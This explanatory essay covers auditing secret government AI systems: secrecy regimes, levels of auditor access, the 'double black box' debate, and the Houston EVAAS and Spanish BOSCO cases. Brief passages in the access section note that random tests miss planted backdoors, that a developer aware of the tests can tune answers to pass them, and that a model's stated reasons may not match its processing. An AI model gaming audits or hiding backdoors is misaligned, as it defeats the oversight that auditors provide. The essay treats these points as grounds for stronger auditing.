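# Independent Auditing of Secret Government AI Systems

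## What governments keep secret and what an audit needs

In an independent audit of a government AI system, someone whom the audited body does not control examines the system against stated criteria and reports a finding. Public bodies use AI to rank tax returns for inspection, search intercepted communications, spot objects in drone footage and select people for further checks by an official. The systems range from scoring formulas that would fit on a page to neural networks with billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The people affected often cannot inspect these systems because a law, a contract or a supplier's claim that the details are proprietary keeps them secret.

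An audit shows a system to only a few people, who examine it on everyone else's behalf and then report, so in principle it can go ahead even where publishing the system would do harm. How far this holds in practice depends on the kind of secrecy that covers the system and on what the auditor has to see.

### Three kinds of secrecy

A secrecy regime is a set of legal rules that lets a state body or its supplier withhold information. Each regime has its own grounds for withholding, rules on who can grant access, and penalties. Three regimes matter for government AI, and a single system can fall under all three.

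Classification is the strictest form of government secrecy. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526*, signed by President Barack Obama in 2009, sets the rules, and the Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, oversees them. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with a written delegation may make the initial decision to classify information. They must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, including weapons systems, intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless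 facts if together they reveal something new, a provision that could cover training data.

To read classified material, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement, and a need to know. A clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may be trusted with classified material up to a given level. The need to know, which outsiders tend to overlook, is a finding by the executive branch that the person requires specific information for an authorized government task. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, gave an example in a podcast interview (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025, *The Double Black Box*). A Justice Department lawyer on a case about nuclear secrets will have access to those secrets but not to information about a counter-terrorism operation elsewhere.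 So a Top Secret clearance does not by itself give an auditor access to any particular material. Agencies may waive the need to know for historians, former senior appointees, and former presidents and vice presidents, but this exception does not cover technical auditors. For the most tightly held projects, called special access programs, an agency head may limit access even within the Information Security Oversight Office to its director.

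Executive Order 13526 prohibits classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. People who already hold the information may challenge its classification, and a panel of officials from six government bodies hears appeals. This safeguard has an obvious gap, because people who cannot see a document cannot show what it conceals.

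Procurement confidentiality comes from the contract or tender under which an agency buys a system. The contracting officer controls what is disclosed, and so, in effect, does the bidder, who marks parts of the offer as proprietary. The reasons are commercial. Bidders should not see each other's prices and designs during the competition, and an agency that reveals its negotiating position weakens it. US law forbids officials to disclose bids and evaluation documents before the award. After the award, license terms and non-disclosure clauses keep information secret, sometimes even from the agency. An agency that bought only scores, not the software that computes them, may have no right to inspect the software and nothing to give an auditor.

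A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as a vendor's source code (the human-readable instructions of a program). The owner claims this status without official approval, and a court reviews the claim only if someone sues. The owner also decides who may see the information, and can show the code to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection. Federal officials who disclose a trade secret without authority risk a fine, dismissal and up to a year in prison.

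Freedom-of-information laws give the public a right to request government records, but they exempt records covered by these regimes. In the US Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 1 covers properly classified records, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a company that keeps information private and supplied it under an assurance of privacy does not have to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. No exemption is specific to procurement, so agencies protect procurement records through Exemption 4, Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberation, and Exemption 3, which applies secrecy rules from other statutes, including one that shields proposals the agency did not write into the contract. Britain's Freedom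 of Information Act 2000 has comparable exemptions, but an authority that invokes commercial interests must weigh them against the public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 does not require this weighing, a difference that matters a good deal for algorithms.

All of these exemptions answer a request from the public at large. Whether one particular auditor may look is a separate matter.

### Why the secrecy exists

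Some of the reasons for secrecy are very good. As Deeks put it in the interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues, governments have to hide sensitive tools from adversaries and cannot do so without also hiding them from their own public. Machine learning makes this argument stronger. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways of making AI systems fail on purpose. Someone who has an image-recognition model's parameters can calculate which small change to the input will fool it, which works far better than guessing from outside. Attacks that researchers developed on openly available models have also worked on closed ones. An enemy who obtained a target-recognition model could therefore use it to design camouflage.

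A tax office is in a similar position toward its own citizens. Suppose its formula flags every return with deductions above 30 percent of income. If the office published the formula, some taxpayers would claim 29 percent the next year, and honest taxpayers would have to make up the lost revenue. For this reason, US tax law lets the Treasury withhold its standards for selecting returns to examine if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. Exemption 7(E) of the Freedom of Information Act similarly protects police techniques whose release could help people get around the law.

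Governments also use secrecy to protect the people and channels that supply their data. An intelligence agency's training sets and logs may contain informants' reports or intercepted messages, and even a list of input types can reveal which channels the agency can read. Under Executive Order 13526, officials presume that unauthorized disclosure of a foreign government's information does damage. This is sensible, because an ally whose material leaks may stop sharing it. Suppliers need secrecy too. Publication permanently ends a trade secret, so a firm that expects to lose one has good reason to raise its price or sell elsewhere, and the government ends up with a worse system.

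These arguments are strong against showing a system to everybody, but much weaker against showing it to one vetted person under a legal duty of silence. They still have some force, because each additional reader could leak information and a report that warns about a weakness can also reveal it. On the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues note that a developer's own employees may be the bigger danger, because rival firms regularly try to hire them. The gaming argument applies only to things people can easily change, which excludes facts such as date of birth.

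### What an auditor has to see

An auditor first needs to know a system's purpose and legal basis, because without them there is nothing to audit against. The text of the law is rarely enough. Deeks, talking to Rozenshtein and colleagues, described an experiment in which Lisa Shay and her co-authors asked 52 programmers to write software that enforces a speed limit, which is about as definite as a law can be. One group was asked to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. Given the same driving data, the three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets. The programmers had to settle questions that the law left open, such as whether three seconds over the limit counts, or whether two offenses within a few miles are one. An auditor needs to know who made such choices and what they chose.

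In the tax office example, the code or model shows how a return becomes a score. The training data help explain why the model treats certain returns as suspicious. If inspectors spent the last decade on restaurants, most known cheats will be restaurant owners, and the model will learn to flag more of them. Logs show which version of the system produced each score and whether an official overruled it. Outcomes show whether the flagged returns were wrong. Nobody knows whether the uninspected returns were wrong, so an auditor will also want a random sample of them inspected. Staff can explain why the office chose its threshold and whether anyone dares to ignore the score.

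Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access to AI systems. With black-box access, an auditor can feed the system inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its parameters and internal activity, and train it further, which can reveal dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including source code, documentation, training data, the developer's own test results, and details of deployment. Not everyone defines these terms the same way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, counts source code as part of white-box access and notes that such access typically excludes the training data. A contract that promises an auditor "white-box access" therefore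 needs to be read closely to see what it covers.

An auditor can learn quite a lot from inputs and outputs alone. The auditor of the tax model, for example, can submit pairs of returns that differ only in the postcode and see whether the score changes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends this black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields evidence about the actual system (documents may describe a different one), works whatever the internal design, and lets the auditor try cases that have not come up yet. The paper also observes that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. For a secret system, this means that stronger access also increases how much could leak.

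Black-box tests cannot show that a failure is absent. If an auditor runs *n* cases drawn at random from real use and sees no failure, the highest failure rate *p* consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is given by (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails in fewer than about one case in 1,000. A system that handles a million cases a year could still fail nearly a thousand times. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when the real inputs are classified. Random tests are close to useless for detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted during training, because they will practically never contain the trigger.

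Casper and colleagues identify further problems with black-box audits. An auditor working from outside cannot distinguish the model from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its stated reasons tend not to match the process that produced the answer. Black-box access is therefore necessary but insufficient. An audit without it can establish little about the real system, and an audit with nothing more can find faults but cannot show that there are none.

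Auditors can be given more access without being handed the model. They can run their own programs on it inside the owner's servers, so that the parameters never leave. They can also work in a secure room on site, or develop tests on a mock model with mock data and submit them for use on the real one. Confidentiality duties and conflict-of-interest rules, like those that bind financial auditors, can support any of these arrangements. Casper and colleagues concede that designing a remote interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure was still an open research problem when they wrote.

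### The double black box

Deeks named the combined difficulty in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The outer box is national-security secrecy, and inside it agencies now use AI systems whose workings even their designers struggle to explain. She assesses the problem against four "public law values": that the government acts lawfully, acts competently, answers for its mistakes, and justifies its decisions. Secrecy already makes all four harder to uphold, and in her Just Security essay of the same name she argues that AI makes each harder still. Besides finding out what an agency did, an overseer must now work out whether its use of an AI tool was lawful, how good the tool's recommendations were, and who is to blame for an algorithm's error.

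The inner box is perhaps not equally opaque to everyone, since its opacity comes partly from the limits of current science and partly from lack of access. Casper and colleagues describe interpretability tools that trace what a model represents internally, but these only work for people who have the model's parameters. Deeks does not expect such tools to eliminate the problem. Her understanding, as a lawyer and not a computer scientist, is that making a system more explainable tends to make it less effective.

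Because the public cannot inspect secret AI systems, Deeks relies on "surrogates" who can. The traditional ones are Congress, the courts, executive-branch lawyers, whistleblowers and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US agencies who report to both the agency head and Congress. An earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates*, added technology companies, states and localities, and foreign allies, which have expertise or access that the executive needs. Deeks (2020) concedes that these added surrogates can check abuses only as long as the executive requires their cooperation.

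Faiza Patel, who co-directs the Liberty and National Security Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, accepts Deeks's account of the problem but doubts much of her solution. Deeks relies most on Congress, and proposes a statute modeled on the one for covert action, under which the president would sign off on high-risk uses of AI and notify Congress. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) replies that notification presumes separate, identifiable acts, whereas a battlefield system may run continuously in the background. She also asks whether the notice should contain the data, an inventory of the data, or a simulation, and who on a congressional staff could evaluate it. Deeks herself grants, in the interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues, that Congress probably cannot reach into the inner box directly. Congress does have the blunt but real power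 to cut off funding until a system reaches some level of accuracy.

Deeks and Patel disagree less about the courts than they appear to. Deeks expects little from courts in general but makes a partial exception for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and approves surveillance. She expects its judges to ask about training data and error rates. Patel is not sure they would, and suggests that Congress require the government to include such details in its applications. Section 702, a program of warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024. The court periodically reviews the program's rules, and Patel would also use that review to examine the AI within it.

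Patel's sharpest disagreement concerns the companies. They sell the systems, press for faster adoption and warn against regulation, so she doubts they will restrain their customer. Privacy and civil liberties offices inside the agencies are better placed but have historically lacked access and resources, and the new chief AI officers have to both promote AI and police it. She considers it critical to have an expert board with access to secrets, modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, provided that Congress gives it a much larger mission and budget. Patel also gives a good example of how secret information can be made public. Congress ordered a declassification review of important surveillance-court opinions, and the public learned from the redacted texts how programs worked that the government had hidden for years.

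Events have supported her doubts more than Deeks's hopes. Patel wanted to build on an October 2024 memorandum that required agencies to keep yearly inventories of their high-impact national-security AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded it on June 5, 2026. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the framework issued alongside the old memorandum had banned some uses outright and set minimum safeguards for others, and that the new memorandum has no equivalent. The new memorandum does order a governance policy, with reporting requirements, within 90 days, as well as a classified annex. Nguyen and Horowitz are less critical in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees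 more continuity than change. Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, describes a move to bring testing in-house and leave accountability with agency heads and commanders. That may well produce better testing, but it is not an independent audit because the executive would be testing its own systems.

The memorandum also weakens the companies' bargaining position. The White House told agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies are also under orders to line up replacement suppliers, so companies acting as surrogates have less of the leverage that comes from being needed.

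An expert board might not stay independent, because the Supreme Court has ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). President Trump had fired two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without cause, and in November James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the courts to preserve that board's independence. The same month, Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that an appeals panel was considering removals at two little-known boards. Deeks told an audience in March 2026 that of her surrogates, "None of them is perfect, none provides comprehensive oversight" (Handrinos, 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*).

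### Five questions

Most surrogates are not auditors. A senator who receives a briefing, an ally who briefly sees a tool on a joint operation and a judge who rules on one application all provide some check, but none of them has examined a system against stated criteria and reported the result. Five questions help determine whether an examination that claims to be an audit is sound. They overlap with a list of common weaknesses that Casper and colleagues take from earlier work by Raji and co-authors, which covers scope, independence, level of access, professionalism and public disclosure. An audit can fail on any one of the five even if it does well on the rest.

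1. Was the auditor independent? A skilled examiner with every file on the desk may still soften the finding if the examined body pays the bill or can end the appointment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, has an appendix on the risks of letting the audited party pay.
2. What could the auditor see? An honest expert who gets only the documentation will end up certifying the documentation.
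3. Could the auditor judge it? Clearance and full access are of little use to someone who cannot tell a sound test of a neural network from a poor one.
4. What did the auditor publish? If a correct finding stays in a classified annex, the public has to take the agency's word for what is in it.
5. What changed as a result? An agency can receive an excellent public report, thank its authors and go on running the system exactly as before.

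## Houston's teacher scores: a trade secret the school district could not check

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District, a public school district in Texas, rated teachers partly by a score that it could not check. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. In 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not test. Nobody had completed an audit by then, although one outside expert had tried.

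### How the score worked

The score came from the Education Value-Added Assessment System, or EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS. A value-added model estimates how much a teacher contributed to students' progress on standardized tests. It compares the progress of a teacher's students with the average progress across the state, so a teacher with weak students can still score well if those students improve.

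SAS described the calculation in a 2016 white paper. For tests that students take every year, SAS first converts results to a scale on which the state average is always 50. A class that averages 50 in fourth grade and 50 in fifth has a gain of zero, meaning it kept its place relative to the rest of the state. The model then assumes that every teacher is average until the data indicate otherwise, a technique called shrinkage. Finally, SAS divides the estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Houston sorted the resulting index into five bands with boundaries at −2, −1, 1 and 2.

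Take an invented fifth-grade teacher with 20 students, whose average fell from 52.0 to 44.9, a gain of −7.1. Suppose that teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and individual students' gains within a class one of 12. In the simplest form of shrinkage, the model keeps this share of the gain:

3² / (3² + 12²/20) = 9 / 16.2 ≈ 0.556

The estimated effect is then −3.94. Its standard error is √(9 × (1 − 0.556)) = 2.0, so the index is −1.97 and the teacher is in the "below" band. If someone typed in one student's latest score four points too low, the class average would drop by 0.2, the index would become −2.03, and the teacher would fall into the bottom band, "well below". If the class had only five students and the same gain of −7.1, the index would be about −0.65, which counts as "no detectable difference" from average.

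In the real calculation, SAS fits the scores of all students in many subjects, grades and years together, carries forward the effects of earlier teachers, and divides the credit when two teachers share a class. Each teacher's score therefore depends on the records of students the teacher never taught.

### From scores to dismissals

Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30 percent in 2014–15, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). In 2012 the district added low value-added scores to its official reasons for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of its "ineffective" teachers, those with an index of −2 or lower. The school board tracked progress toward this goal, and the district judged principals on it. Over three school years,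 the share of these teachers who left rose from 20.3 to 25.0 percent.

The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone on the score alone, but the court read the record differently. Four teachers had received letters saying that the board accepted a recommendation to dismiss them for weak student progress or low value-added growth. Dozens more had taken severance packages after the district proposed to end their contracts over performance and student progress. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, wrote that Houston had dismissed 221 teachers in one year over their scores, a figure that does not appear in the opinion.

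### What the district and the expert could see

Houston bought finished teacher scores from SAS, which treated its source code and the details of its method as trade secrets and refused to reveal them even to the district. When the teachers requested this information in the lawsuit and under the state's public-information law, the district said it did not have it. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores itself nor paid anyone else to. Yet the American Educational Research Association, the main professional body in the field, holds a district that uses such a model responsible for monitoring it, as the teachers' expert Audrey Amrein-Beardsley noted in VAMboozled!'s *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*. She reported that the district was paying an estimated $500,000 a year for the scores.

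The district would not promptly correct even a known mistake. It told teachers that changing one person's information meant rerunning the whole analysis, which the district would have to pay for and which might change everyone else's scores.

The lawsuit gave the teachers' other expert, the Berkeley economist Jesse Rothstein, limited access to the system. After months of negotiation with SAS over a protective order (a court order that lets one side of a case see confidential material under strict limits on its use), he got to view the program code on a laptop in the office of SAS's lawyer in San Francisco. He still could not reproduce the scores. He said the information from the district was "far from sufficient", and each score came from a complex series of programs that used the records of every student in the district and sometimes the state.

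Rothstein was independent of both the district and SAS, although he was working for one side of a lawsuit. He also had the right expertise, since he studies these models. But he didn't have enough access to recompute a score. An auditor can learn how a program is written by reading its code on somebody else's laptop, but to verify a particular result, the auditor also needs the exact inputs and settings, and preferably a way to run the program.

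He learned more from the district's data. VAMboozled! reports that he built a different value-added model, ran it on Houston's records, and got quite different rankings. He found that EVAAS scores swung widely from year to year, and that the system too often marked teachers as different from average when a correct calculation would not have. Teachers with few students were overwhelmingly placed in the middle band, as in the invented example of a class of five. Teachers of children still learning English were less likely to get good scores, but nobody could tell whether they taught less well or the model was biased against them. These findings are useful for understanding the model in general, but a teacher could not use them to check whether SAS had calculated her own score correctly.

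### SAS's defense

SAS had some grounds for objecting to the label "secret algorithm". Its white paper includes the model's equations. Pennsylvania has used the system since 2006, and its Department of Education's *Methodology, Research & Statewide Data* page describes the method as published since 1998 and nationally peer reviewed. The model's creator, William Sanders, told Education Week (2008) that researchers had duplicated and tested it in three studies. SAS wrote in *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) that its models largely follow the American Statistical Association's recommendations. According to SAS's list of supporting research, WestEd, a consultant to North Carolina's education department, recommended EVAAS after comparing the options.

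SAS also disputes that its model is biased against teachers of poor students. It argues that the model needs no separate adjustment for poverty because, if poverty holds a student back every year, the student's earlier scores already reflect it. The company says shrinkage protects good teachers from being labeled ineffective on the basis of too little data.

*Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System* analyzed the results of more than 1,700 Houston teachers and found the model about as valid and reliable as other value-added models, but possibly more biased. Vosters, Guarino and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding and evaluating the SAS EVAAS Univariate Response Model*, examined the version that SAS uses when students do not take a test every year, and noted that evaluators had paid little attention to either version. Outsiders could therefore study the method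 without the code, but a teacher facing dismissal needs to know whether SAS applied it correctly to the right students.

### The ruling

The district asked for summary judgment, a decision in its favor without a trial. On May 4, 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith granted it on every claim but one. People often wrongly describe this ruling as a final judgment for the teachers.

The surviving claim was procedural due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property. A job under contract counts as property. In the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Texas, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error. Smith relied on a 1982 case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over a drug test. Their urine samples no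 longer existed when they wanted to retest them. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and a chance to question its director, but neither could show whether the laboratory had made a mistake with their samples, so the appeals court overturned the dismissals.

The court thought the teachers had a stronger case in one respect, because drug testing is routine and widely accepted, whereas the district conceded that academics disagreed about value-added scores. Smith also defined accuracy narrowly, as correct calculation by the vendor's own rules, from the right data, with working software. Published equations therefore did not help the district on that point.

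The district replied that the Constitution does not entitle anyone to replicate a score to the last decimal point. Smith answered that SAS calculated scores to two decimals and that a hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. The district also called the score just one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith did not believe an officer would feel free to disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

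The district argued that due process does not let teachers put SAS out of business by forcing it to disclose its trade secrets. Smith accepted this, but held that those secrets did not allow the district to violate its employees' rights either. If a public agency bases employment decisions on a secret algorithm that teachers cannot challenge, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This fitted what the teachers wanted, since they had sued the district, not SAS, and asked for an injunction against using the scores to end contracts. Campaigners in Spain, by contrast, fought for the source code of a public program.

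The other claims failed because they attacked the quality of the score, and judges give governments a lot of discretion there. A policy needs only a rational link to a legitimate goal, and even an imprecise measure can provide one. Rothstein had conceded under questioning that there was pretty good evidence of a correlation between EVAAS scores and a teacher's effect on test results. A Tennessee judge had earlier suggested that rating teachers by whether the local baseball team had a winning season would fail the test. Smith also rejected the claim that the policy was too vague, since teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. Finally, the teachers claimed unequal treatment because the district pressed supervisors to bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores, but Smith could not see how this practice sorted teachers into classes.

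The secrecy was therefore the district's main legal weakness. If SAS had let teachers recompute their scores, the district could perhaps have kept using a mediocre model to dismiss them.

### Settlement without an audit

The two sides settled in October 2017. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release by the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who cannot independently test or challenge them, to set up a panel of administrators and teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district could still use the scores for dismissals if a vendor let teachers check them, but the union's local president said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

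The lawsuit was only part of the reason Houston stopped using the scores. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, and had not replaced it. But it had told the court that it was considering new value-added models, including EVAAS. The settlement stopped the district from again using unverifiable scores as grounds for dismissal.

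So a right to a remedy can defeat a secret system that nobody has audited. The teachers did not have to prove that any score was wrong, which they could not have done without the access they were denied. The drawback is that nobody found out whether any scores were wrong, including teachers who had left over a low one, and other districts learned nothing about the reliability of SAS's code.

The remedy also applies only when the Constitution protects what a person stands to lose. Teachers who missed out on bonuses lost another Tennessee case because a bonus, unlike a contract job, was not their property. This limit matters for later uses of the system, such as Utah's Teacher Merit Award program, for which SAS now supplies a model. Meanwhile, Wisconsin's highest court had allowed judges to consult a proprietary risk score in sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence.

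### After Houston

*Houston, We Have a Lawsuit* (Paige and Amrein-Beardsley, 2020) reports that federal challenges to value-added models had failed until the Houston ruling. A state court in New Mexico had already gone further, suspending all consequences for individual teachers until the state proved its system reliable and fair, according to VAMboozled!'s *New Mexico's Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston's Precedent-Setting Ruling*. More than two years later, the trial had not taken place. Putting the burden of proof on the state protected teachers in the meantime, but it did not produce an audit.

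The market for value-added measures barely changed. The Texas Education Agency's *Update on Teacher Evaluations in Texas*, issued after a separate settlement, told districts they could still use them. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2018) found that SAS was still selling EVAAS to states and districts, and *Moving forward while looking back* (2020) noted that several states still required or permitted such models, though their use may have been declining.

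A more recent proposal would give agencies a reason to arrange the audit themselves. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that courts should stop deferring to agencies simply because of their expertise, and should defer where an agency has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. He calls this "deference to audit". Each system would have a dossier recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A large enough update would count as a change to the rule the system applies, so the agency would have to go through a new legal procedure. The incentive could matter because federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

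Houston would have received no deference under this test because it had done no audit. An agency that buys its AI would need a purchase contract that gives auditors access. The standard would also have to specify whether an agency may audit itself.

A harder problem with using the proposal in a case like Houston's is that an audit of the whole system may not reveal an error in one teacher's score. Caputo expects deference to audit to save effort because one evaluation of a system can support many decisions. But the air traffic controllers in *Banks* won because they could not check their own samples, even though they knew how the laboratory generally worked. A good audit of EVAAS would likewise have told a teacher how often SAS makes mistakes, but she would still have needed a way to find out whether it had made one in her case.

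## Spain's electricity discount: the fight for a public program's source code

Spain's government wrote and owns BOSCO, the program that decides which households get a discount on their electricity bills. It therefore could not argue, as Houston's school district did, that someone else owned the code. In September 2018 Civio, a non-profit foundation in Madrid that monitors public institutions, asked for the code. The government refused, mainly on grounds of intellectual property and public security. The Supreme Court ruled for Civio seven years later, but at the end of 2025 Civio still did not have the code.

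### How BOSCO decides

Spain introduced the discount, the *bono social*, in 2009 for an estimated five million households. After a 2016 court ruling, the government tightened the rules, and everyone who already had the discount had to reapply by the end of 2018, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code in the Spanish Court* (2026), an account by the campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE).

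A public decree from 2017 sets the criteria for the discount. A household qualifies if its income is below a limit, which depends on household size and can rise if, for example, a member has a disability or is a victim of gender violence. Large families and pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever their income.

An applicant goes to an electricity company, which enters the household's details into BOSCO on the ministry's website. BOSCO checks them against official databases and returns one of three answers: the household meets the requirements, it does not, or the check was impossible. The company has to follow the answer. The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) judgment *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025) explains that a negative answer comes without reasons. This keeps the company from learning a customer's income or whether she has suffered violence, which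 it has no business knowing. But applicants had no other way to learn the reasons, so they did not know what to dispute.

FSFE reports that close to 1.5 million people had the discount after the re-registration, down from 2.4 million under the old rules and far below the estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. *Spain*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, reports half a million refusals. The rules had become stricter and many people may never have applied, so these figures do not show that BOSCO was at fault. Civio itself blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals, as well as the software, in *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019).

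### Finding errors without the code

Civio became suspicious after people who had been unable to get the discount contacted the foundation. One was a retired widow who, according to FSFE, was entitled to it even if her income was over the limit. BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio later told the courts that the program wrongly refused widows and asked large families for consent that the law did not require.

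By then the ministry had given Civio a functional analysis, which sets out what BOSCO should do, and a set of test cases, which lists typical applicants and the program's response to each. In European AI Fund's *Interview with David Cabo from Civio*, Cabo said the foundation wanted the code to look for more mistakes in "the second half of the process", where programmers turn the specification into a running system.

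The specification alone is not enough to check the program. Suppose it sets the income limit at "no more than €10,000 a year", but a programmer writes "less than €10,000". A household with exactly €10,000 would then lose the discount. Thousands of people may draw the same standard pension, and if it came to exactly €10,000, the program would refuse all of them. Someone reading the specification would find nothing wrong. Civio might find the mistake by trying out invented households on a test copy of BOSCO, but only if somebody thought to test that exact income.

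No court confirmed Civio's errors. The first judge to hear the case thought the allegation unfounded, on the strength of the same documents.

### A regulator and two courts

On September 17, 2018, Civio requested the technical specification, the test results, the source code and anything else that would explain how BOSCO worked. The ministry did not answer, which counts as a refusal, and on November 27 Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, Spain's freedom-of-information authority. The ministry then argued that disclosure would endanger national and public security, and that others could copy the program without a license. It also claimed that source code was not public information.

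On February 18, 2019, the council ordered the release of everything requested except the source code. It rejected the security ground because the ministry had barely argued it, but accepted the intellectual-property ground for withholding the code. According to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance's *Source code of the telematic application of the social bond*, copyright law and international treaties protect source code as a written work.

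Civio went to court on June 20, 2019. The state revived its security argument, this time with two expert reports, and on December 30, 2021, a judge of the Central Administrative Court accepted both security and copyright as grounds for withholding the code. Copyright in Spain does not cover laws or official decisions, and Civio argued that BOSCO's code was in effect one of these because it translated the decree into the instructions that settled each case. The judge replied that BOSCO was only a tool in a procedure run by officials, and that anyone who disagreed with a refusal could challenge it. The judge also rejected Civio's narrower request for only the part of the code that makes the decision, because it came too late.

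The Audiencia Nacional, the court that heard the appeal, agreed on April 30, 2024. It held that public bodies can own copyright like anyone else and that this alone defeated the request. It found the state's evidence on security conclusive and noted that Civio could have offered expert evidence. Civio also had to pay legal costs, a serious deterrent for a small foundation that wants to check a public program.

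### What an attacker gains from the code

One of the state's reports came from the head of the unit that runs BOSCO, and the other from the National Cryptologic Centre, a government security agency. The first described an attacker who studies the code and finds a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw the defenders do not yet know about. Because antivirus tools would not recognize the attack and no fix would exist, the attacker would have time to read or alter records of applicants' incomes and disabilities, try to break into the ministry's other databases, send fraudulent messages in the ministry's name, or use its computers to mine cryptocurrency.

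Civio (2025) called the two reports' arguments "bizarre", which seems unfair. Suppose BOSCO pasted whatever an electricity company typed into the identity-number box straight into a database command. Someone could type part of another command there and get back other people's records. An attacker with the source code could find this flaw by reading it and exploit it on the first try, instead of testing many inputs in many boxes and risking an alarm with each failure. Source code may also contain passwords that a programmer forgot to remove, or show which outside software the program uses, so that an attacker can look up that software's known flaws.

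Even so, many security engineers refuse to count hidden code as a defense. The principle goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An owner can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a whole program takes far longer, and every programmer, contractor and administrator who works on it could leak it. Swedish authorities recently investigated a reported leak of e-government code, according to torre.news' *Sweden investigates potential e-govt platform hack*, although the supplier said the hack had not compromised any current source code.

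In the example, keeping the code secret leaves the careless line in place. The proper fix is to make the program treat anything typed into the box as data, never as a command. Reading that line then no longer helps an attacker. If the code is public, outside readers may also spot the line and report it before someone exploits it.

This is a good argument for designing programs that stay secure after publication, but it does not show that an existing program will. Programmers who expected nobody to read their code may have been careless. An electricity discount program will also attract far fewer friendly readers than a popular operating system, and one hostile reader is enough to exploit a flaw. The state was therefore right to worry about publishing an unreviewed program with links to sensitive databases. A ministry can remove the passwords and fix the flaws it finds before it hands over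 the code, but this takes money and skilled staff. The state's worry about undiscovered flaws in the operating system and other commercial products was weaker, because BOSCO's code would reveal little about those flaws.

The Dutch welfare-fraud model was kept secret to stop people from gaming it, but gaming was hardly an issue with BOSCO, because anyone could already read its criteria in the decree.

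### How the Supreme Court weighed the two grounds

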